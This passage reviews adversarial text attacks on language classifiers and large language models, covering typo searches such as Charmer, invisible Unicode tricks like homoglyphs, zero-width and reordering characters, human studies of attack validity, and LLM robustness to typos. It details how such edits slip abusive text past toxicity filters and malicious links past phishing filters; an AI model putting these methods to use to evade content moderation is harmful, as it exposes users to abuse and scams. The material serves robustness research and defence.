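Li and colleagues tested ten sentiment services and models on IMDB film reviews. TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, changing 1.2% and 5.7% of the words, and 70.1% of the time against Google's. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and succeeded 68.1% of the time against Amazon's service, 56.3% against Microsoft's and 43.6% against Google's. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing each typo, because TextBugger could also replace whole words. The results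 are for the 2018 versions of the services, and the companies told the researchers they would fix the fault in their next versions.

Some successful edits were barely errors. Six changes to one review fooled a convolutional network, and one of them only changed "no" to "No". Li and colleagues suspected that the network's word vectors represented the two as different words.

### Trying every typo

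DeepWordBug and TextBugger both choose where to edit before making any edit. Pruthi and colleagues instead tried every permitted typo in every eligible word of a short film review, stopping when one flipped the label. For two edits, they kept the single edit that left the model least confident and then tried every typo in the remaining words. The one-edit search is exhaustive, so it finds the true worst case for its perturbation set, but the two-edit search is greedy and may miss the worst pair of edits.

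They ran it on recurrent networks with three forms of input and on BERT, which reads word pieces:

| Input to the classifier | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Models that take characters or word pieces as input coped worse with misspellings than whole-word models, even though most of the misspelled word is still there. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of options the attacker has. A whole-word model treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" alike, so the attacker has in effect one thing to try. For a character or word-piece model, each misspelling is a different input, and any of them may cause an error. BERT also differs from the other three models in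 design and training, so the comparison among the recurrent networks is cleaner evidence, and it shows the same result.

Types of edit that give the attacker more options did more harm, which fits this account. "Beautiful" allows six swaps of neighbouring inner letters, seven deletions and about 200 insertions. After one edit, BERT's accuracy on sentiment was 64.1% for swaps, 59.2% for deletions, 54.3% for neighbouring-key substitutions and 46.2% for insertions. Edits also did harm on a second task, judging whether two sentences meant the same. On 200 sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and 31% with two.

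However, this search is slow. In later tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it took an average of 49 seconds per news item, compared with 0.8 seconds for DeepWordBug.

### Charmer: one operation for every edit

Charmer (Abad Rocamora et al., 2024) keeps most of the thoroughness with less computation. It is score-based and needs no gradients, so unlike HotFlip's character attack, it also works on models that don't read text character by character.

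Insertions, deletions and replacements normally need separate handling. Charmer avoids this by expanding the text, which means putting an empty marker before the first character, after the last, and between every neighbouring pair. With a dot for the marker, "Hello" becomes

·H·e·l·l·o·

which has 11 positions. Every edit now consists of writing one symbol at one position and then contracting the text by removing all the markers:

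| Position | Symbol written there | Result | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the second "l") | p | Helpo | replacement |
| 9 (the gap after it) | p | Hellpo | insertion |
| 8 (the second "l") | empty marker | Helo | deletion |

Suppose the alphabet has 27 characters (the letters, ignoring case, plus the space). Counting the marker, 28 symbols can be written at each position, which gives at most (27 + 1) × 11 = 308 candidates. Only 292 of these are different strings, including "Hello" itself, because some choices produce the same string. For example, deleting either "l" gives "Helo".

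A film review has far more positions, so Charmer first finds out which ones matter. Each round goes as follows.

1. Expand the current text. Write a space at each position in turn (or the empty marker, if there is a space there already), contract, and query the model.
2. Score each result by its loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct one. The label has flipped once this number is above zero.
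3. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
4. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet and the empty marker.
5. Keep the one text with the highest loss. If the model now gets it wrong, stop. Otherwise start again from step 1 with this text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

"Hello" has fewer than the 20 positions Charmer keeps, so the selection would save nothing. If the attacker kept only three, a round would take 11 queries to test positions and 3 × 28 = 84 to test characters, or 95 instead of 308. The saving grows with the length of the text. The reviews in SST-2, a standard set of single-sentence film reviews, have 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 70 characters, trying every change at every position would take about 15,200 queries per round, and Charmer's selection reduces this to about 1,630.

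Inserting a space only shows whether the model is sensitive to a change at that position, and the best character to put there is usually a different one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this shortcut on a BERT classifier with a limit of one edit. Success rose as they kept more positions, but the gain beyond 20 was too small to justify the extra time. Positions chosen by inserting a space did much better than the same number chosen at random. Charmer is still a greedy search, but it tests the positions again after every edit, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger do not redo their word rankings.

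These results are for attacks on SST-2 against models with no defence. "Edits" is the average edit distance in characters. The fast version of Charmer keeps one position per round instead of 20.

| Attack | BERT: success rate | Edits | Llama 2-Chat 7B: success rate | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 5.97 | 41.9% | 8.99 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.74 | 50.8% | 5.24 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.9% | 2.22 | not tested | |
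| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.17 | 85.8% | 20.91 |
| Charmer, fast version | 100% | 1.74 | 95.5% | 2.55 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | not tested | |

The figures show that two or three well-chosen character changes were still enough to make Llama 2 fail, although it is much larger than BERT. BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, from 2023, so the figures do not show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

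TextFooler's edit counts are high because it replaces whole words, and changing "superb" to "splendid" changes several characters, so the counts do not show which attack reads more naturally. TextBugger performs worse than DeepWordBug here, the reverse of the earlier result on commercial services. A likely reason is that TextBugger checks how similar its altered text is to the original, and DeepWordBug does not. In the attacks on BERT, TextBugger's successful texts scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.80 for DeepWordBug's.

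Charmer may outperform the exhaustive search partly because its looser rules let it edit first letters, short words, punctuation and spaces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore ran it on the same BERT model under restrictions close to those of Pruthi and colleagues. It still succeeded 96.7% of the time, with 1.86 edits on average, so the restrictions do little to protect an undefended model.

Longer texts took more edits. On news items, Charmer's attacks on BERT succeeded 98.5% of the time, averaging 3.68 edits and 8.7 seconds per item. The fast version succeeded 95.9% of the time, averaging 4.85 edits and 3.1 seconds.

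To attack Llama 2, the researchers placed the review between two pieces of instruction and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible labels as its next token. Because querying a model this large takes a lot of compute, they used only Charmer's fast version. They also masked each token in turn to find the most important ones, then tested positions only there. An attacker who sees only the written answer could not run this search unchanged. Transferring adversarial examples from another model works less well. In tests across several models, the success rate fell considerably when the target was not the model that Charmer had searched on, and TextFooler's examples transferred no better.

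### Changes that the eye misses

A reader who looks closely can see every typo described so far, but other changes can be invisible. Computers store text as numbers, and different numbers can appear as the same shape on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, covered 143,859 characters in 2021, and the font determines how each one looks. As early as July 2000, a scammer used the address paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", to collect PayPal passwords.

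Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four such tricks as attacks on language models:

| Trick | What the attacker does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | Replaces Latin "a" with Cyrillic "а" | A rare or unknown word |
| Invisible characters | Inserts characters that have no width, such as the zero-width space | Unknown tokens, or a word cut into shorter ones |
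| Reordering codes | Stores letters in a different order, with codes that make the screen show the usual order | The letters in their stored order |
| Deletion codes | Inserts an extra letter followed by a backspace | The extra letter |

Reordering codes exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and documents often mix them with English. In one example, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234" but the stored digits are 4321, so a translation system writes 4321 in its French version. Deletion codes such as backspaces can hide added letters. In one example, five hidden letters with backspaces lowered a classifier's estimate that "You are a coward and a fool" is toxic from 96.8% to 8.2%. Deletion codes are the hardest to use in practice because most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard. The attacker therefore cannot rely on a victim to copy and paste the text,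 and has to send the raw characters directly to the model.

Attackers outside research had already used invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which lists 24 usable zero-width characters, mentions a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers put such characters inside malicious web addresses to get the addresses past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

There remains the question of where to put the changes. Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a search that needs no gradients. It starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that says where to make the changes and which characters to use. To challenge a candidate, it picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

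a + F × (b − c),

where F is a fixed weight. It mixes some of the resulting numbers into the candidate and keeps the new version if it does at least as much damage. The search ran for at most ten rounds. A budget of one allowed one invisible character, one look-alike, one hidden letter with its backspace, or one pair of characters stored in swapped order, which takes ten inserted codes.

With budgets of up to five, they attacked models for five tasks:

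- **Toxic comments.** On 250 toxic sentences, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions each degraded IBM's open classifier, by up to 75%.
- **Inference between sentences.** The model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Attackers who aimed at one particular answer got it up to 80.0% of the time, where about 33% would be expected without any change, since one of the three targets was the correct answer.
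- **Names in text.** Attackers made a BERT model give a chosen label to some part of the text up to 90.2% of the time.
- **Emotions.** They obtained a chosen emotion label up to 79.2% of the time from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.
- **Translation.** Quality fell as the budget grew, for open and commercial systems alike.

Hiding the model's scores barely reduced attackers' success in the inference task. In this hard-label attack, where they saw only the final label, they still succeeded up to 79.6% of the time. However, the test used 100 sentences and allowed unlimited queries.

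Invisible characters had no effect on the toxicity, name and emotion models. Boucher and colleagues thought those models had either been trained on such characters or used tokenisers that ignored them. The second explanation fits the two BERT-type models, because BERT's standard tokeniser removes control and formatting characters before it splits the text. It would also remove backspaces and reordering codes, but the extra letters and scrambled order would remain, which would explain why attacks using them still worked.

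With a budget of ten, the four invisible tricks did about as well as five older, visible attacks on the same inference model. Their advantage is that readers don't notice them, so an attacker can use a larger budget. Boucher and colleagues put 250 invisible characters into a Google search for "The meaning of life". The plain phrase had returned about 990 million results, and the altered query returned none. It looks identical to the original but has an edit distance of 250 from it, while a single obvious typo has a distance of 1. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to whether people will notice this kind of change.

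The attack also tends to find the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used look-alike and invisible characters to attack systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. The search often altered names and main verbs, which misled the classifier and also affected evidence retrieval.

### Stylised letters

Unicode also has complete alphabets in decorative styles, such as bold (𝐠𝐨𝐨𝐝) and circled (ⓖⓞⓞⓓ) letters, which people use in names and posts on social media. Readers notice the unusual style immediately but can still read the words easily. Computers treat each decorative letter as a separate character, unrelated to the ordinary letter unless a program converts it. Writing a word in one of these styles therefore changes every character, which is far more than the one or two edits that Charmer needs, but keeps the word's spelling and meaning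 intact.

*TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) tests large language models on text rewritten in one of five Unicode letter styles. The wording and grammar stay the same, and a person can still read the text without effort. Depending on the model and task, performance fell by 29% to 92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6% to 88.5% on closed models from the Gemini and GPT families.

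## Do the altered texts still mean the same to human readers?

An attack proves a model wrong only if the correct answer stays the same after the text is altered. Attack programs cannot check this directly, so they rely on automatic scores, which allow some odd rewrites. One reviewer wrote that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a BERT classifier changed its label from positive to negative. Many people would also label the altered version negative, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

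*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) sets two tests. An altered text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if people take it for human writing. The motorbike review fails the first test. TextFooler also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase passes the first test because it is still praise, but hardly anyone would write it.

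An altered text can keep its label even when its meaning changes. Replacing "romantic" with "funny" in a positive film review changes its meaning, but the review is still positive. How much the meaning can change without affecting the label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely matters for sentiment, but it matters when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid is running" does not imply "a girl is running".

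### What people make of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs altered by TextFooler, with two native English speakers for each task. People gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. On a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar, the altered texts' similarity to the originals averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs. Grammar scores for the reviews fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

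Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, got a much worse result when they instead asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They chose this question because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They collected ten answers for each text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 and the genetic attack's scored 2.70. In a separate test with short film reviews, people marked 57% of TextFooler's versions as computer-altered, compared with 19% of the originals.

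They then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter limits and the same search. From further surveys they chose a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and they added a grammar checker. The attack on BERT now mostly failed:

| Texts | Meaning preserved (1–5): original limits | Strict limits | Attack success rate: original limits | Strict limits |
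|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success rates. Without it, the rates rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

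A better search did not help much either. Under the strict limits, the genetic attack's search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, and needed about 160 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's original limits, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. Since the genetic search did better under both sets of limits, TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser limits.

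Some of the lost successes were valid, because strict thresholds reject good replacements along with bad ones. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair substitute, but the strict version found no acceptable attack on that review.

In the largest of these studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed the results to 378 adults, using more than 3,000 texts in all. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later compared four more altered texts with their originals.

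| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (greedy search) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
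| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE (masked language model) | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers mislabeled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error. The overall rate is less informative than the results for each attack, because readers did about as well on texts from the first four attacks as on the originals, but little better than a coin toss on those from BAE and CLARE.

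The TextFooler row also helps to reconcile the two earlier studies. TextFooler's changes usually preserve the label, as Jin and colleagues found, but often change the meaning, as Morris and colleagues found. Most readers also notice that something is wrong. In the texts they suspected, participants picked out 45% of the changed words without knowing how many there were.

These texts were all English reviews of at most 50 words. The researchers sampled evenly from lightly and heavily altered texts, so the mix may differ from what an attack normally produces. This matters more for the naturalness results than for the validity results, because heavier changes made people more suspicious but did not affect how often they gave the correct label.

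### Why so many "synonyms" are not synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the replacement words, starting with those used by PWWS. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense, but it pools the synonyms for all of a word's senses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, the verb means to speak well of something, and WordNet lists "commend" for that sense. PWWS also includes "urge" and "advocate", which WordNet lists for another sense, to push for something.

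Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items, only about 20% were replaced with a synonym for the sense used in the text. Another 75% were replaced with a synonym for a different sense, as when "analyzed his blood" became "analyzed his lineage". A program assigned the senses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

The other common sources of candidates, word vectors and masked language models, have a different weakness. Both rely on context, and antonyms often appear in similar contexts. Ordinary word vectors therefore place antonyms close together, and a masked language model can propose a word's antonym as its replacement. TextFooler uses vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, but the remaining neighbours are not necessarily synonyms.

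Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and sorted the top 30 candidates from each source. These are the average numbers per list:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
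| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The adjustment removed the antonyms, but most of the remaining candidates were only loosely related to the original words. In one news item, TextFooler turned a "manned rocket" into a "desolate bomb". BERT rarely suggests an antonym, perhaps once in every 11 to 17 lists. But an attack searches for words that change the label, and antonyms do that very well, so it will tend to select one whenever the filters allow it. This probably contributes to the poor validity of BAE and CLARE.

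WordNet is a strict test, however, because a word it does not list as a synonym may still be a reasonable substitute. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the last column. TextFooler draws on lists like the one in the first row, and its altered film and business reviews mostly kept their labels.

### Why similarity scores miss the bad replacements

The sentence-similarity filter can miss substitutions like "desolate bomb" that it is meant to catch, because two sentences that share nearly all their words get nearly the same vector. Most of the models that produce these vectors never learned to distinguish such pairs.

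Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, using a single type of replacement at a time, such as synonyms or antonyms. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Replacing ten words with random common words, in items averaging 39 words, still left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher. The minimum score BERT-Attack requires is never more than 0.7. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the similarity model directly, swapping words for their antonyms while keeping the score as high as possible.

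Comparing single words works better for detecting antonyms. The adjusted vectors separate them from right-sense synonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score drops to 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. It is 0.43 for other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing, because a form such as "recommends" lies closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does.

The strict version of TextFooler raises the word-similarity threshold, which favours substitutions that change a word's tense or number. These often break the grammar, and the grammar checker misses most of the errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news items, the checker found 0.97 errors per item. The strict attack may therefore introduce grammatical errors even though the checker found no new ones.

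Researchers keep using automatic scores because human judging is inefficient and expensive, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The *Q-FAKER* attack (2025) still measures quality by sentence similarity, fluency as scored by a language model, and the number of added grammatical errors.

### How many attacks survive a check by people?

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) present AdvGLUE, a benchmark containing altered versions of five standard language tests. Five trained crowd workers judged each machine-made candidate text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four workers agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

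According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the attacks' output either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The paper's detailed figures do not support this. Automatic filters removed most candidates before annotation because they did not also fool two other models or because they changed more than 15% of the words. For the five word-level and typo attacks on short film reviews, about 22% of candidates reached the annotators and about 10% survived, so the annotators rejected roughly half of what they saw. They may have rejected some of these because the original reviews were ambiguous.

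In the same figures, texts with typos survived more often than texts with swapped words. AdvGLUE's version of TextBugger made only typos, while TextFooler swapped words. Of the film reviews that reached the annotators, 78% of TextBugger's survived, compared with 37% of TextFooler's. TextBugger's survival rate was also higher on the other four tests, ranging from about 45% to 74%, while TextFooler's ranged from 22% to 43%.

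This supports the claim that typos preserve meaning better than word swaps. Morris and colleagues explain that a misspelling keeps the meaning as long as readers can work out the intended word. A small edit distance does not guarantee that, since changing one letter turns "not" into "now". Attacks that are allowed to edit short words, such as Charmer, can make such changes.

Models also fail on altered texts that people read correctly. DeBERTa, which the researchers had not used to create the attacks, averaged 92.7% on the original tests, 74.9% on the surviving typos and 65.1% on TextFooler's surviving texts. The altered texts had already fooled three other models, so these results confirm the weakness but don't measure how common it is.

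### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about how natural altered text must be. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that a practical attack must be unnoticeable and preserve both grammar and meaning, because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that fake news and phishing emails must persuade a person after passing the filter, and that awkward wording exposes them. They excluded typos from their study, reasoning that people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them.

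In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. They collected datasets on security tasks and proposed an attack based on simple rules. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) makes a similar case for crude spelling changes. Spammers and people posting on social media are unlikely to have the model access that a word-substitution search requires, and their readers only need to decipher the message.

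Whether altered text needs to look natural depends on the attacker. Someone posting abuse wants the victim to understand it and loses nothing if the spelling looks strange. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document, know that someone has altered it, and don't care. A phisher posing as a bank, however, does need natural text. All of these attackers need readers to understand the message, so every attack must pass the test of validity.

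### What this does to published success rates

How much to discount an attack's success rate depends on how strictly the altered text must keep the original meaning. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of short film reviews. If readers would give the original label to about 86% of the altered versions, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, then TextFooler fooled the model without changing the readers' label on about 74% of the reviews. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and texts. Under the strict limits on meaning, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of the reviews.

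Rankings of attacks can change too. BERT-Attack left BERT with slightly lower accuracy than TextFooler did, but readers correctly labeled only 71% of its texts, compared with 86% of TextFooler's. Accounting for this difference could easily reverse the two attacks' ranking.

Invalid texts also distort measurements of how well defences work. A classifier that still labelled the "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" review positive would count as robust, even though it had failed to detect a real change in the review's meaning.

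## How much do typos and word swaps harm current large language models?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted BERT and other older models. Researchers have tested newer large language models mainly with random typos. Fewer tests use a search to find the most harmful typos, and those described below used models from 2023 and early 2024. The newest model in any of the tests is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. Stronger models have come out since, and the results may not hold for them.

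### Typos that imitate human typing

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models with MulTypo, a program that imitates how people mistype in 12 languages.

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate. A rate of 10% puts four typos into a 40-word question.
2. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because people make more typos in longer words. Skip numbers, whether in digits or in words, since a typo there could change the correct answer.
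3. Pick a position in the word, favouring later letters.
4. Make one of four errors: hit a neighbouring key, add a stray letter, leave a letter out, or swap two neighbouring letters that a trained typist types with different hands.
5. Halve the word's chance of being picked again, and return to step 2.

In "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", each nine-letter word has a 24% chance of getting the first typo and each five-letter word an 18% chance. In English, people judged 10.0 out of 15 altered sentences natural, compared with 4.8 when the program adding the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

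The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. The harm depended strongly on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models were almost as good at judging whether one sentence follows from another as they were without typos, but their reading-comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Performance on mathematics and translation also fell. At a typo rate of 70%, the Qwen models solved about 27% of school mathematics problems, down from about 40%.

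The language mattered as well. This table gives the share of its clean score that each family lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over all tasks:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | gained 0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
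| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen lost a larger share of its score in English than in German, French or Russian, and Gemma lost nothing in Greek. OLMo's small loss in Bengali is little evidence of robustness, because it scored only 20.3 there without typos.

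Random typos that ignore keyboard layout can exaggerate the harm done by ordinary typos. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos on one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 40% of words affected, the model scored 42.7 on mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with errors that Wikipedia editors had corrected, and 26.0 with random typos. The Wikipedia collection also contains some whole-word replacements, so MulTypo may be closer to real typing than this comparison suggests.

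### Tests of stronger models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 alongside open models. They used six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and much heavier typos, giving every word a 50% chance of being misspelled but leaving mathematical expressions alone. In separate runs they scattered extra spaces through the text, even inside words, or had GPT-4o reword the questions with different vocabulary. The average accuracies were:

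| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Extra spaces | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 69.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 59.1% | 66.6% |
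| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 46.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost about four points when roughly half the words were misspelled, fewer than any other model tested. Extra spaces lowered its score more than typos did. GPT-5 lost as many points to typos as the smallest Qwen model did, but it ran with almost no reasoning, so the result does not show how it performs with its usual settings.

Few of these errors came from questions that had lost information needed for the answer. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 altered questions, including ones with missing or split words, and found five with this problem. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 94% of a smaller sample.

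Average accuracy hides changes that cancel out, as when an alteration makes a model miss one question and get another right. Romanou and colleagues therefore score each answer Y as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, for every question D and every altered version P of it, and split the variance of these scores in two:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second when a model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. If a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four, the total variance is 0.1875. The difference between the questions contributes 0.0625, and the alterations contribute 0.125, or two thirds of the total.

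In the actual tests, alterations to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Typos alone must account for less, because these shares also include the effects of every other alteration in the study, such as quotation marks around the prompt, and any chance variation between runs.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with lighter typos. They changed one letter in 10% of the words, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters, and ran the model with its built-in reasoning switched off and then set to high. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K:

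| Test | Reasoning off: unaltered | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Reasoning high: unaltered | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

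Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points may be chance. Unlike MulTypo's, these typos could fall on numbers. Swapping the digits of "16" gives "61", which changes the correct answer, so part of the drop on GSM8K comes from altered problems rather than the model's sensitivity to typos. In four smaller open models, character swaps turned a correct answer wrong 77% of the time when they fell on a numeral, compared with 33% when they fell elsewhere.

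The losses on the other tests also look large for so few typos. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of words with a wrong key to 30%, Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.4% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. Romanou and colleagues misspelled more words and measured much smaller losses in models of similar size. The two studies used different tests, and they may also have allowed typos in different parts of the prompt. A typo in the label of an answer option, for example, could do more harm than one in the question.

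The results in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) fall between these two. Typos in 5% of the words cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 82.1% to 74.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 66.7% to 51.0%. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.8%, so more than half of its drop had already occurred at 5%.

### Japanese, French and compressed models

Japanese typists usually enter sounds in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one slip can garble a whole word. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, put such errors into 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions, 56.2%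 with swapped keys and 54.2% with wrong keys.

Other errors that look just as bad did almost no harm. Users sometimes type an English word without switching off Japanese input conversion, which turns "tanh" into a mixture of Japanese and Roman characters. The models averaged 60.9% on questions containing such words, the same as on the original questions. Full-width Roman letters and digits also made no difference.

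*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that keyboard typos in French lowered six models' scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Zhu and colleagues found a much larger drop in Chinese, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 94% to 64% on school mathematics. But they replaced characters with neighbours in the Unicode list, and people who type Chinese by sound would rarely make such errors.

Many people run compressed versions of open models to save memory. The usual method, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more sensitive to 15 kinds of change to a question, including typos, emoji, slang and words translated into other languages. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on altered trivia questions was nearly the same after compression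 to 4 bits as before.

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits generally did better on these questions than a smaller one at higher precision. Qwen3 32B at 4 bits, for example, uses about as much memory as Qwen3 8B at 16 bits. Compressing the models to 2 bits changed their behaviour far more and generally made them much worse.

Ayadi and colleagues also conclude that quantisation makes models more robust, but they base this on the models' uncertainty scores rather than their accuracy. Under typos and other changes, several of the 4-bit models' uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original model's did. That would help a user decide which answers to check, but it does not mean the 4-bit models made fewer mistakes.

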